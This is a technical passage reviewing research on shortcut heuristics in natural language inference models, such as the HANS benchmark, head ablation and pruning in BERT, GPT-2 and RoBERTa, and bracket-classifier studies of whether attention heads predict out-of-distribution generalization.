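Michel and colleagues ablated BERT's heads on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs that tests *natural language inference*. "Finally she turned back to him" *entails* "She turned to him", because the second must be true if the first is. "You outwitted me" *contradicts* "You have never outwitted me". The sentence "i live in Carrollton" is *neutral* towards "I have a house in Carrollton", because a person who lives there may or may not own a house there.

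McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models solve many such pairs with simple rules about word overlap. They described three heuristics, each a special case of the one above it:

| Heuristic | What the first sentence supposedly entails | A pair on which the heuristic fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" → "The doctor paid the actor" |
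| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | Any complete phrase or clause in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept" |

The training data favours all three heuristics. In MultiNLI's training set, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs for which the lexical overlap heuristic gives the right label and 261 for which it gives the wrong one, a purity of 89% in the terms of the actor-name experiment. For the constituent heuristic the counts are 1,004 and 58, a purity of 95%. Even the 261 exceptions to the lexical overlap heuristic may not teach a model much, because 133 of them have a negation in the first sentence only, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get those right by learning a second rule about negation while keeping the overlap heuristic.

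Only about 0.6% of training pairs fit the strict definition, but looser forms of overlap are common. Ravuru and Srivastava looked for pairs that share more than half the words of the shorter sentence, and found that 39% of entailment pairs do. Of all the pairs with that much overlap, 54% were entailments, compared with a third of the whole sample.

McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to separate the heuristics from real inference. For each heuristic, they wrote five sentence templates on which it works and five on which it fails, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template, or 30,000 in all. They chose nouns and verbs that combine freely, so that a model could not get a pair right just by knowing that students read books and not the reverse. HANS has only two labels, "entailment" and "non-entailment", because it was often unclear whether a non-entailed pair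 was neutral or a contradiction. If a model answers with either of those, the answer counts as "non-entailment". A model that always follows the heuristics scores 100% on the half of HANS where they work, 0% on the half where they fail and 50% overall.

The four models that McCoy and colleagues tested came close to this. They were almost always right on the entailed half, but their accuracy on the other half was below 10% in most cases. BERT misclassified every pair that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Other tests had found that BERT handles grammar that depends on telling subjects from objects, so McCoy and colleagues attributed much of the failure to the training data. Adding HANS-like examples to the training set reduced the problem.

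PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) is a similar challenge set for paraphrase classifiers. These classifiers are often trained on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. PAWS contains pairs such as "How is Perth better than Melbourne?" and "How is Melbourne better than Perth?", which share every word but differ in meaning.

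### A hundred runs of the same training

HANS scores depend heavily on chance in training. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, varying only the starting weights of the small output layer and the order of the training examples. The resulting models were nearly identical on ordinary MultiNLI pairs. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and any two models gave the same label to 93% of the pairs on average. But accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on subject-object swaps, with a mean of 19%, and from 4% to 76% on another subcase. On some subcases accuracy hardly varied because every model failed them. For example, no run got more than 4% of the non-entailed passives right.

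The components that ablation identifies as responsible for one model's HANS score may not be responsible for another's, even if both models were trained with the same recipe. Similarly, a gain of a few points in HANS accuracy is weak evidence that a method works unless the gain recurs over several training runs.

### Pruning one model in many ways

Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, found similar variation inside a single trained model. They fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI, froze its weights and searched for subnetworks that behave like the whole. The search is a form of mean ablation with an adjustable strength. Write a component's output as μ + δ(x), its average plus whatever is particular to this text. Bhaskar and colleagues gave every head and MLP layer a mask value m and replaced its output with

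μ + m · δ(x)

At m = 1 the component works normally, and at m = 0 it is mean-ablated. The search then runs as follows:

1. Compare the full model's label probabilities p with the subnetwork's probabilities q, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)) over the labels y. It is zero when the two agree.
2. Adjust the masks by gradient descent to reduce this divergence. A penalty pulls the share of removed components, the *sparsity*, towards a chosen target such as 50%.
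3. Add random noise to the masks during the search, in a way that pushes most of them towards exactly 0 or 1.
4. Round the masks to 0 or 1 with a threshold and test the subnetwork that remains.

Work on prompted classifiers calls similar values learned gates. The target is the full model's own predictions, so a mask is not rewarded for being more accurate than the full model. Because of the noise, different random seeds lead to different subnetworks. Bhaskar and colleagues used 12 seeds for each sparsity. The search could remove MLP layers but never did, so the subnetworks differ only in their heads.

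They concentrated on the four HANS subcases that the full model handled best. The right answer to all of them is "non-entailment":

| Subcase | Heuristic | Example | Full model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | Lexical overlap | "The doctor advised the president" → "The president advised the doctor" | 86.7% |
| Preposition | Lexical overlap | "The tourist by the manager saw the artists" → "The artists saw the manager" | 73.5% |
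| If-clause | Constituent | "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" → "The doctor resigned" | 33.0% |
| Reported clause | Constituent | "The lawyers believed that the tourists shouted" → "The tourists shouted" | 33.4% |

This model does unusually well on swaps. Its score of 86.7% is higher than that of any of the 100 BERT models in the seed study, although Bhaskar and colleagues used a different version of BERT and trained it for five passes through the data instead of three.

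With half of the model's components pruned, all 12 subnetworks stayed within 3 points of the full model on MultiNLI, but their accuracy on HANS if-clauses ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. The highest-scoring subnetwork beat the full model on if-clauses by 17 points, so pruning can raise a HANS score as well as lower it. That subnetwork got only 19.5% of the swaps right, while another scored 18.0% on if-clauses and 41.4% on swaps.

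At 70% sparsity, the subnetworks still scored 74–76% on MultiNLI, but almost all of them failed nearly all of the harder HANS subcases. A subnetwork can therefore keep most of the model's ordinary accuracy without being able to resist the heuristics. A developer who pruned a model to save memory and tested it only on MultiNLI would not see this failure.

### The competing-subnetworks hypothesis

One explanation for such results comes from research on *grokking*, in which a small network trained on a toy algorithmic task sometimes memorises its training examples first and, much later, abruptly starts to get new ones right. According to the competing-subnetworks hypothesis, the network contains one subnetwork that memorises and another that generalises, and training eventually switches it from the first to the second. Li, Gai and Zhang similarly assume separate parts in their theory of shortcut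 learning. If this assumption held for BERT, a shortcut could in principle be removed simply by finding the subnetwork that implements it and switching that subnetwork off.

BERT's training looks a little like grokking. Accuracy on MultiNLI levels off early, but accuracy on the harder half of HANS starts to rise much later. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore tested two predictions of the hypothesis.

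The hypothesis implies that the subnetworks for different solutions share no components. But Bhaskar and colleagues found nine heads that appeared in all 24 subnetworks, 12 of which partly generalized and 12 of which did not. Twelve random subnetworks at 70% sparsity would share about 0.00008 heads on average. They found the same nine heads when they pruned a copy of the model saved just before it began to generalize. They call these heads the *heuristic core*.

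The hypothesis also implies that a model's *effective size* on a dataset, meaning the size of the smallest subnetwork whose accuracy is within 3 points of the full model's, should fall as the model generalizes. Effective size falls in grokking because a sparse general solution replaces a dense memorized one. In BERT, it stayed roughly flat on MultiNLI and rose steeply on HANS. By the end of training, no subnetwork with more than 30% of the model's components removed did as well on HANS as the full model. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that BERT first learns a core of heads that compute simple features and later adds heads that build on them.

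The case against competing subnetworks is persuasive, but parts of the evidence are weaker than they look. Effective size is low early in training partly because of how it is defined. When the full model still labels nearly every HANS pair "entailment", any subnetwork that does the same will match it. The size at the end of training is more informative, but the search rewarded agreement with the full model rather than accuracy on HANS, so it might have missed a sparse subnetwork that does well on HANS.

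The comparison with random subnetworks is also very easy to pass. All 24 searches had the same objective, so any head that is useful for MultiNLI would tend to survive every time. The core heads appear in every subnetwork the search found, but that doesn't show that every good subnetwork needs them. In fact, one of the paper's own ablations produces a good subnetwork without three of the nine core heads. With everything else left in place, the model loses 2.9 points on MultiNLI, which still counts as a match under the 3-point rule.

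### Switching off the core heads

If the nine heads carried the shortcut, removing them should help on HANS. Bhaskar and colleagues ablated each one separately from the full model, and then three of them together:

| Ablated | MultiNLI | Swap | Preposition | If-clause | Reported clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% | 73.5% | 33.0% | 33.4% |
| One head outside the core (average) | 83.2% | 86.2% | 73.1% | 33.5% | 34.1% |
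| 2.3 | 83.2% | 79.3% | 72.3% | 28.8% | 28.9% |
| 2.5 | 83.4% | 70.3% | 58.6% | 28.5% | 23.6% |
| 3.7 | 83.5% | 68.6% | 60.2% | 28.2% | 23.0% |
| 3.11 | 83.5% | 81.8% | 70.1% | 31.0% | 32.9% |
| 4.0 | 82.9% | 45.4% | 41.8% | 21.2% | 12.7% |
| 8.2 | 83.7% | 84.5% | 69.5% | 31.6% | 27.5% |
| 8.11 | 81.0% | 88.3% | 76.5% | 37.6% | 34.1% |
| 9.9 | 83.4% | 87.7% | 74.2% | 36.1% | 32.4% |
| 10.10 | 81.5% | 84.7% | 72.2% | 41.1% | 38.7% |
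| 2.5, 3.7 and 4.0 | 80.4% | 3.6% | 11.1% | 20.1% | 4.7% |

Removing the early heads has the opposite effect from what one would expect if they implemented a shortcut. Removing head 4.0 alone lowers accuracy by 0.4 points on MultiNLI and 41.3 points on swaps. Removing it together with 2.5 and 3.7 lowers MultiNLI accuracy by 2.9 points and takes swaps from 86.7% to 3.6%. These heads are essential on the shifted set, which would be hard to tell from in-distribution accuracy alone.

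Bhaskar and colleagues describe the joint losses as more than the sum of the single ones. This holds for the two lexical overlap subcases but not for the two constituent subcases. On swaps, the three single losses add up to 75.8 points and the joint loss is 83.1. On prepositions, the single losses add up to 59.9 points and the joint loss is 62.4. On if-clauses, the single losses add up to 21.1 points but the joint loss is 12.9, barely more than the loss from head 4.0 alone. On reported clauses, they add up to 40.9 points and the joint loss is 28.7, but that comparison is unfair because a model that starts at 33.4% cannot lose 40.9 points.

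Even a joint accuracy loss larger than the sum of the separate losses doesn't prove that the heads interact. Suppose the correct label for a pair leads "entailment" by 2.5 logits, and ablating any one of three heads reduces that lead by 1. No single ablation changes the predicted label, but ablating all three does. Accuracy then falls by more than the sum of the separate losses, although the effects on the logits add.

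Four of the nine core heads, including 2.5, 3.7 and 4.0, attend from a word in one sentence to the same word in the other. Other core heads in the lower layers attend to the previous or next token, and those in the higher layers often attend to the separator between the sentences. The study of the Laya model found that attention patterns can be a poor guide to what matters, but here the ablations single out three heads with the same simple pattern.

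The same heads also matter for paraphrases. When Bhaskar and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on QQP and repeated the search, eight heads appeared in every subnetwork, and five of those were in the MultiNLI core. Ablating head 4.0 lowered performance on QQP by 1 point and cut accuracy on the non-equivalent PAWS pairs from 14.8% to 3.3%. These heads probably already matched repeated words in the pretrained BERT, since two separately fine-tuned models would otherwise be unlikely to use the same ones. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest this but did not test it.

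A classifier can use word matches in two ways. A crude rule can count them and predict "entailment" when there are many. A better rule can compare the roles of the matched words. For example, "doctor" is the subject of the first sentence and the object of the second, so the two describe different events. Later heads can make this comparison only if the words have already been matched, so on this account, removing the early heads takes away the input the better rule needs.

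On this account, "heuristic core" is a slightly misleading name. Without heads 2.5, 3.7 and 4.0, the model labels 96% of the swaps "entailment", as the heuristic predicts, so these heads are not necessary for the heuristic. Either the remaining heads still detect overlap (8.11 also attends to repeated words), or the model outputs "entailment" whenever it detects no mismatch. The ablation shows that the three heads are necessary for overcoming the shortcut. The evidence that they also contribute to it comes from their attention patterns and their presence in the sparse subnetworks.

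### The late heads

Bhaskar and colleagues conclude from these results that ablating the heuristic components cannot make the model more robust. That is right for the early heads, but their table contains exceptions among the late ones. Removing head 8.11 raised accuracy on all four HANS subcases, by 0.7 to 4.6 points. Removing head 10.10 raised accuracy on if-clauses from 33.0% to 41.1% and on reported clauses from 33.4% to 38.7%, and lowered it on the other two subcases by 2 points or less. Each subcase has 1,000 pairs, so a change of a point or two could be chance, but a rise of 8 points is unlikely to be.

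Removing either of these two heads also lowered MultiNLI accuracy the most, by 2.3 and 1.8 points, while removing any other single core head lowered it by at most 0.4. A head that helps in-distribution but hurts after the shift is a candidate for carrying a shortcut. The paraphrase model has a similar split between early and late layers. Removing head 9.1, 9.9 or 11.6 raised its PAWS accuracy by 1.4 to 2.3 points and barely lowered its QQP accuracy.

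The claim that ablation cannot add robustness is therefore too broad. The table fits a narrower claim, that removing the early word-matching heads destroys robustness and removing certain late heads may add a little. The gains are small next to those from the actor-name experiment, and Bhaskar and colleagues did not report the effect of removing both 8.11 and 10.10. The gains also come from one fine-tuned model, because the 12 seeds varied the search for subnetworks, not the training of the classifier. The seed study gives good reason to expect other classifiers to differ.

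### Could a shift towards one label explain it?

All four HANS subcases have the same correct answer, and so do the PAWS pairs that Bhaskar and colleagues used. An ablation could therefore lower all four HANS scores by making the model favour "entailment" on every input, or raise them all by making it favour the other labels, even if it had no effect on the model's use of word overlap.

For the early heads, MultiNLI provides a partial check. About two thirds of its pairs are not entailments. If the joint ablation had flipped those at a similar rate to the swaps, accuracy would have dropped by about half, but it dropped by only 2.9 points. The effect is therefore much stronger for swaps than for ordinary pairs. A constant push towards "entailment" could still explain this difference, because it would flip only the pairs that were close to the boundary, and the swaps may have been closer than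 most.

The differences between subcases make a constant push towards "entailment" less likely. Accuracy was 54 points higher on swaps than on if-clauses before the joint ablation, and 16 points lower afterwards. A constant push could produce this reversal only if the model had got most of the swaps right by a narrow margin and a fifth of the if-clauses right by a wide one. The published accuracies don't rule that out, but a specific loss of word-matching information is the simpler explanation. Logit differences for the individual pairs would distinguish the two explanations. The entailed half of HANS would not help much, because BERT already gets nearly all of it right and a push towards "entailment" could barely raise its accuracy.

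Scores on the entailed half would be very informative for the late heads, since a push away from "entailment" would lower them. Bhaskar and colleagues do not report these scores for BERT's individual heads, but they repeated the experiment on GPT-2 and report them there. GPT-2 did badly on most of the non-entailed subcases, so the only one they used was if-clauses, where it scored 47.4%. They also used an entailed subcase with "since", where it scored 88.8%. "Since the artist slept, the actor ran" entails "The artist slept", so the two subcases have nearly the same form but opposite answers.

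Twelve heads appeared in all of the GPT-2 subnetworks. For ten of the twelve, ablation moved the two scores in opposite directions:

| Ablated GPT-2 head | MultiNLI | If-clause (not entailed) | Since-clause (entailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.8 | −12.9 | +3.6 |
| 4.9 | −0.6 | −12.9 | +3.1 |
| 5.5 | −1.3 | +10.2 | −3.7 |
| 4.11 | −1.1 | +7.1 | −0.4 |

A shift between labels would produce this pattern. The changes on if-clauses are larger, but a score near 50% usually means that more pairs lie close to the boundary, so the same shift would flip more of them. Head 4.11 is the most interesting exception. Removing it raised the score on if-clauses by 7.1 points and lowered the score on since-clauses by only 0.4, which makes it a better candidate for a harmful component than head 5.5, even though removing 5.5 gained more on if-clauses.

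GPT-2 differs from BERT in another way that fits this reading. Sparser BERT subnetworks did worse on the non-entailed pairs, whereas increasing GPT-2's sparsity from 40% to 60% raised the average on if-clauses from 26.9% to 33.9% and lowered it on since-clauses from 92.0% to 79.9%. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 also learned heuristics for contradiction, but a general drift away from "entailment" as the damage accumulates would produce the same pattern.

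Results on RoBERTa are closer to those on BERT. Its subnetworks at 50% sparsity scored from 46.0% to 87.0% on swaps but stayed within 3.4 points of the full model on MultiNLI. Removing head 6.11, the most important of the 11 heads they shared, left MultiNLI accuracy unchanged and cut accuracy on the preposition subcase from 93.2% to 73.9%. The losses are smaller than in BERT, perhaps because RoBERTa is already better at the task and has more ways of solving it.

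### Changing the training instead

Two later studies tried to improve HANS scores without removing heads. Ravuru and Srivastava edited sentence pairs to confirm that BERT and RoBERTa use word overlap and to measure how strongly they do so. A language model rewrote entailed pairs to share fewer words but keep the same label, and a second language model checked the label without being shown the expected one. When the edit removed an overlap of more than two words, the classifiers' probability for "entailment" fell by 15 points on average. It fell by 13 and 11 points for two stricter measures of overlap.

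These figures probably overstate the reliance somewhat. A human reviewer audited 50 edited inference pairs and judged that five had not strictly kept their label. A paraphrase with few shared words can also make the inference harder, so even a model that did not use overlap might become less confident. The edits often removed several patterns at once, so the drop for one pattern can include the effect of others.

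Ravuru and Srivastava then used the confirmed patterns to retrain the classifiers. Their best method on HANS was a *product of experts*. A small model sees only whether each pattern is present, and during training its probabilities multiply those of the main model:

p(y) ∝ p_main(y) × p_pattern(y)

When word overlap predicts the right label, the small model supplies most of the correct prediction, so the main model gains little by learning the same rule. When overlap misleads, the main model has to correct the small model's error. After training, the main model makes predictions alone. The best version also gave extra weight to rare combinations of pattern and label. It raised BERT's overall HANS accuracy by 12.58 points while lowering MultiNLI accuracy by at most 1.2 points. RoBERTa's HANS accuracy rose 4.1 points from 74.5%.

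They also tried LEACE, which is closer to ablation. It finds the directions in the model's activations that encode the patterns and projects them out. The results for BERT show how misleading the non-entailed pairs can be by themselves:

| BERT | Lexical overlap, not entailed | Subsequence, not entailed | Constituent, not entailed | HANS overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 9.5% | 1.4% | 5.3% | 52.4% |
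| Product of experts, reweighted | 55.5% | 19.3% | 34.7% | 65.0% |
| LEACE | 50.2% | 35.8% | 34.3% | 57.3% |

LEACE has the higher average accuracy over the three non-entailed columns, at 40% against 37%. But it also reduced accuracy to 72% on the entailed pairs and by about 15 points on MultiNLI. Much of its apparent gain comes from a damaged model predicting "entailment" less often. LEACE would have looked successful if tested only on Bhaskar and colleagues' four subcases.

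The product of experts may have a milder version of the same problem. Ravuru and Srivastava report accuracy above 97% on entailed pairs for every method except LEACE, but their overall score for the best method implies about 93%, down from about 99%. The average gain of 31 points on non-entailed pairs still outweighs that drop.

The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. Each figure is an average over three training runs, and for the unweighted version of the method, accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs was 37%, 51% and 75%. The starting accuracy was also low compared with the 100 BERT models in the seed study, which averaged about 57% on HANS overall. Measured against that average, the improvement would be about 8 points.

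Retraining only the output layer worked best on a dataset of toxic comments, but here it lowered BERT's MultiNLI score by 3.4 points without a matching gain in robustness. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that an output layer on top of a frozen network is too limited to correct syntactic patterns spread over three labels. This fits the ablation results. If detecting a swap depends on early heads that match words and later heads that compare their roles, a new output layer cannot make that comparison when the frozen network has not.

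### Turning heads up

Kumon and Yanaka (2026) tried the reverse of ablation in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*. They multiplied the outputs of selected heads by a factor α, where α = 0 would be zero ablation and α = 1 leaves the model unchanged.

They found the heads while studying *filler-gap dependencies*, not by looking for effects on HANS. In "The man knows who the teacher liked", for example, "who" is the object of "liked" although it comes earlier. They used activation patching between such sentences and versions with "that" in place of "who", and identified a few heads that carry information from "who" to the verb. In Pythia 1B, a billion-parameter language model, turning up three of these heads generally improved performance on a separate test of filler-gap sentences. It also helped with verb agreement across an intervening phrase, so the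 heads may track sentence structure more generally.

The HANS experiment used Gemma 3 1B IT, a small instruction-tuned model from Google, as a classifier with a few examples in the prompt. The unchanged model scored 52.3%. Scaling the heads up raised the score to 53.5% at α = 1.2 and 54.9% at α = 1.5, while scaling them down to α = 0.8 lowered it to 51.6%.

The gain of 2.6 points is small, and at 54.9% the model is still not far above the 50% it would get by always answering "entailment". The result's main strength is that the heads came from a different task, so the choice could not have been tailored to HANS. The result comes from a single run, and Kumon and Yanaka do not give separate scores for entailed and non-entailed pairs. Switching answers from "entailment" to "non-entailment" at random would gain nothing on a balanced set, because the model would lose as many entailed pairs as it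 gained non-entailed ones. The rise therefore suggests that the model became slightly better at telling them apart, or that it already had some information about sentence structure and used more of it once its preference for "entailment" weakened.

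## Bracket classifiers trained where two rules agree

MultiNLI's training set contains at least a few exceptions to the lexical overlap heuristic. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025) built a task whose training set has none. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets, and two rules give the right label for every training string. With so many models, they could check whether a type of attention head that tends to occur in models that follow a rule also helps carry out that rule.

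### Two rules and one set of labels

Each string consists of opening and closing round brackets, and the classifier labels it "true" or "false". The *counting rule* accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The *nesting rule* also requires every closing bracket to close an earlier opening one. Both rules can be written in terms of the *depth* at position j:

d(j) = opening brackets up to j − closing brackets up to j

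For a string of length n, the counting rule requires d(n) = 0. The nesting rule requires this and also d(j) ≥ 0 at every position j.

| String | Depth at each position | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where such strings occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `()(())` | 1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 | True | True | Training and in-distribution test |
| `)((` | −1, 0, 1 | False | False | Training and in-distribution test |
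| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | True | False | Shifted test only |

Half of the training strings satisfy both rules and half satisfy neither. A model that has learned either rule therefore classifies every training string correctly. A larger in-distribution test set would not help determine which rule it learned, because the rules agree on every string from that distribution. They disagree on `())(`, which has two brackets of each kind but closes one that was never opened. The shifted set contains 1,000 strings of this type.

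Li, Wattenberg and colleagues score the shifted set by the nesting rule, so a perfect nesting model gets 100% and a perfect counting model gets 0%. They call this a convention, and it determines which heads count as harmful. If the task were only to check that a file has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, nesting would be the mistake and a score of 90% would become 10%. If ablating a head raises the score under one convention, it lowers the score under the other, although the model's outputs are the same. Someone has to choose the rule because the training data fits both, whereas in HANS the meaning of the English sentences determines the right label.

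### What the 270 models learned

The models had one, two or three layers, with two or four heads per layer. Li, Wattenberg and colleagues also tried three values of *weight decay*, a setting that shrinks the network's weights during training. For each of the 18 combinations, they trained 15 models, using five sets of starting weights and three orders of the training data. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy in-distribution.

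On the shifted set, 66 models scored exactly 0%, and 61 of those had one layer. Another 28 models scored at least 90%, all with two or three layers, but only three of them rejected every shifted string. Two-layer models mostly came close to the nesting rule, while three-layer models varied widely. The number of heads per layer made no significant difference. As with HANS, scores depended heavily on chance in training. Changing only the starting weights or only the data order could move the shifted score by more than 90 points.

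Weight decay pushed one-layer and three-layer models towards counting and two-layer models towards nesting. A developer therefore could not assume that stronger regularization would remove whichever rule was unwanted.

Twelve one-layer models, all trained without weight decay, instead answered "true" on shifted strings if the first bracket was an opening one and "false" otherwise, which scores about 55%. Alone, this heuristic would score only 75% in-distribution, since it accepts half of the false strings. Li, Wattenberg and colleagues suggest that it comes from a *vestigial circuit*, a leftover from early training that the models learned to suppress on familiar strings but not on shifted ones.

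A simpler possibility is that the model applies a single rule to both sets and suppresses nothing. It would accept a string when the counts match and the first bracket is an opening one. This rule is right on every training string, because properly nested strings always start with an opening bracket and the other training strings all have unequal counts. On the shifted set, the counts always match, so the rule's output depends only on the first bracket. Under either explanation, the part of the network that checks the first bracket could have almost no effect on in-distribution accuracy and still determine the label of every shifted string.

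### Heads that track depth

The classifier makes its prediction at a marker token after the last bracket, so Li, Wattenberg and colleagues examined how much each head attends from that marker to each bracket. They looked for heads whose attention separates positions with negative depth, where the string violates the nesting rule, from all the others. A head separates the positions in a string if some attention threshold puts all the negative ones on one side and all the rest on the other. It counts as *hierarchical* if it does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position.

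There were two main types of attention head. A *negative-depth head*, called a *violation-detecting head* in the revised version of the paper, always attends more to the negative positions. A *sign-matching head* attends to negative positions if the string ends at a negative depth, and to the other positions if it ends at zero or above.

| String | Negative-depth head attends most to | Sign-matching head attends most to |
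|---|---|---|
| `())`, ends at −1 | Third bracket | Third bracket |
| `)((`, ends at +1 | First bracket | Second and third |
| `())(`, ends at 0 | Third bracket | First, second and fourth |

Among the models with at least one hierarchical head in-distribution, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% had only the negative-depth type, 8% had both and 2% had neither. No model had a hierarchical head in its first layer.

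Almost all the models with a hierarchical head followed the nesting rule on shifted strings (precision 0.96), but about a third of the models that followed the rule had no such head (recall 0.68). When Li, Wattenberg and colleagues instead classified the heads by their behaviour on shifted strings, both types of head correlated with following the nesting rule about equally strongly.

They also tested prediction on models held out from the fitting. The scores below give the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen other model, so 0.5 is chance:

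| Information used | Random held-out models | Held-out combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Part of the 0.85 comes from one-layer models, which are easy to predict because they never have these heads and never learn nesting. The right-hand column is a better test because it compares models with the same number of layers and the same weight decay. There, the heads still predict something that the training settings do not. But the five general statistics, such as the largest attention weight and the average position attended to, predict just as well, and none of them measures nesting depth. So attention contains information about which rule a model learned, but predicting the rule doesn't require identifying a head that tracks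 nesting.

### Flattening the attention

To test whether the heads contribute to the classification, Li, Wattenberg and colleagues replaced every head's attention with equal attention to all earlier tokens. This *uniform attention ablation* is milder than zero ablation because the head still copies information forward, though it can no longer copy more from some tokens than from others.

They ran it in three forms:

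1. Flatten all the heads in a model at once. This treats every model alike, however many hierarchical heads it has, but it also removes the patterns of all the other heads.
2. Flatten one head at a time. The effects were weaker, and they went in the same direction.
3. Replace each head's pattern with its average pattern over the shifted set, either in all heads at once or in one at a time. This again gave the same result.

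Models with negative-depth heads became worse at nesting when they lost these patterns, so those heads support the nesting rule. Models with sign-matching heads became better at nesting when they lost them. The presence of sign-matching heads therefore predicts that a model will follow the nesting rule, even though these heads work against the rule on the strings where it matters.

A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose each position in the first layer averages the brackets so far, counting +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one. For `())(` the averages are 1, 0, −1/3 and 0. An MLP layer can then flag the third position because its average is negative. In the second layer, a head at the final marker collects the flags. A negative-depth head puts nearly all its attention on the flagged position and receives a signal near 1, while a sign-matching head attends to the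 other three and receives almost nothing. Flattening attention over the four brackets changes either signal to 1/4, which weakens it in the negative-depth head and strengthens it in the sign-matching one.

Li, Wattenberg and colleagues did not trace this computation in their models, but it fits several of their results. It needs two layers, and their one-layer models never learned nesting. It can also work without selective attention, which would explain the nesting models that have no hierarchical head. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, had already shown that flat attention is enough for a closely related bracket task, and they warned against interpreting parts of a network in isolation.

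The example also suggests why a head that hinders a rule can be a reliable sign of that rule. A late head can sort positions by depth only if earlier layers have computed the depth. A sign-matching head therefore shows that the network contains the information needed for nesting, which other heads may be using. Li, Wattenberg and colleagues themselves suggest that the heads may be side effects of learning the nesting rule, or useful heads that malfunction on shifted strings.

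As in the non-entailed half of HANS, every shifted string has the same correct label, so a general push towards "false" would also look like an improvement. The entailed half of HANS provides a check for this, but the bracket task cannot have an equivalent, because every string that the nesting rule accepts also satisfies the counting rule. A uniform push is not the most likely explanation, however, because it would have to go in opposite directions in models with sign-matching heads and models with negative-depth heads.

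### The same heads on familiar strings

Flattening all the attention lowered in-distribution accuracy by only 0.5 points on average, and the effects on the two test sets were only weakly correlated across models (0.24). Li, Wattenberg and colleagues suggest that the models have backup routes that work on familiar strings and fail on shifted ones. They conclude that the lack of an in-distribution effect from an ablation is weak evidence that a component is unimportant. That seems right, and it is a problem for anyone who screens components on in-distribution data to decide which ones to ablate.

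Classifying the heads in-distribution causes a further problem. The opposite effects of the two types appear only when the heads are classified by what they do on shifted strings:

| Head type | Effect of ablation on shifted accuracy, heads classified in-distribution | Effect of ablation on shifted accuracy, heads classified on the shifted set |
|---|---|---|
| Negative-depth | Tends to fall | Falls |
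| Sign-matching | Tends to fall | Rises |

The difference arises because heads can change type. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching in-distribution became negative-depth heads on the shifted set. The data's construction makes this less surprising. In-distribution, any string that reaches a negative depth is false, and false strings have unequal counts, so they never end at depth zero, whereas every shifted string does. The in-distribution strings therefore can't show whether a "sign-matching" head treats zero like a positive number or a negative one, which determines where it attends after the shift.

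So a researcher with only in-distribution data could use these heads to predict which models will follow the nesting rule, but could not tell which heads to remove. Removing every head that appeared to be sign-matching would have made models worse at nesting more often than better.

### Does a good predictor have to be a cause?

Li, Wattenberg and colleagues argue from these results that interpretability researchers should judge an explanation partly by how well it predicts behaviour on new data, even if ablation does not confirm it. They compare their method to twin studies in genetics, which can be informative without editing any genes.

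*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* reports a contrasting result. Across symbol manipulation, knowledge retrieval and instruction following, the most robust predictors of whether a language model's answer is correct were features with a distinctive causal role. Predictors that ignored causal role did worse on shifted data. The two results are compatible because they concern different questions. Whether a particular answer is right depends on what the model computes for that input, so features that take part in the computation have an obvious advantage. Li, Wattenberg and colleagues compared whole models, and a by-product of learning the rule can be as informative for that purpose as the parts that apply it.

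Other comparisons across models have found useful correlations, though these would not show a developer which component to switch off. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) scored 48 image classifiers by how similar each class's circuit remained across visual styles and how distinct it stayed from the circuits of other classes. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on unfamiliar styles, against 0.58 for the best of three standard measures that compare activations. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) reports a similar link in language models, but notes that it cannot yet explain the link or predict when it should break down.

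The ablation result must therefore take priority in locating a shortcut. If someone wanted a model to follow the nesting rule and kept its sign-matching heads because they correlate with nesting, they would be keeping components that make the model worse.

### From brackets to English

Li, Wattenberg and colleagues repeated the study with a task closer to natural language, in which a model turns a statement into a yes/no question. The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, so "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" becomes "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary, which gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" In the training data, the first auxiliary was always the main clause's, so both rules again fitted.

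The analysis covered 79 models with six layers of eight heads, which differed essentially only in their random seeds. The head of interest attends to the main auxiliary from the marker that requests a question. Of the 79 models, 59 had at least one such head in their first three layers, and those models tended to follow the correct rule more often on shifted sentences. But ablating the heads changed the score on shifted sentences by an average of only +0.2 points with mean patterns and −0.7 points with flat attention. Neither change was statistically significant, and every model kept its perfect in-distribution accuracy.

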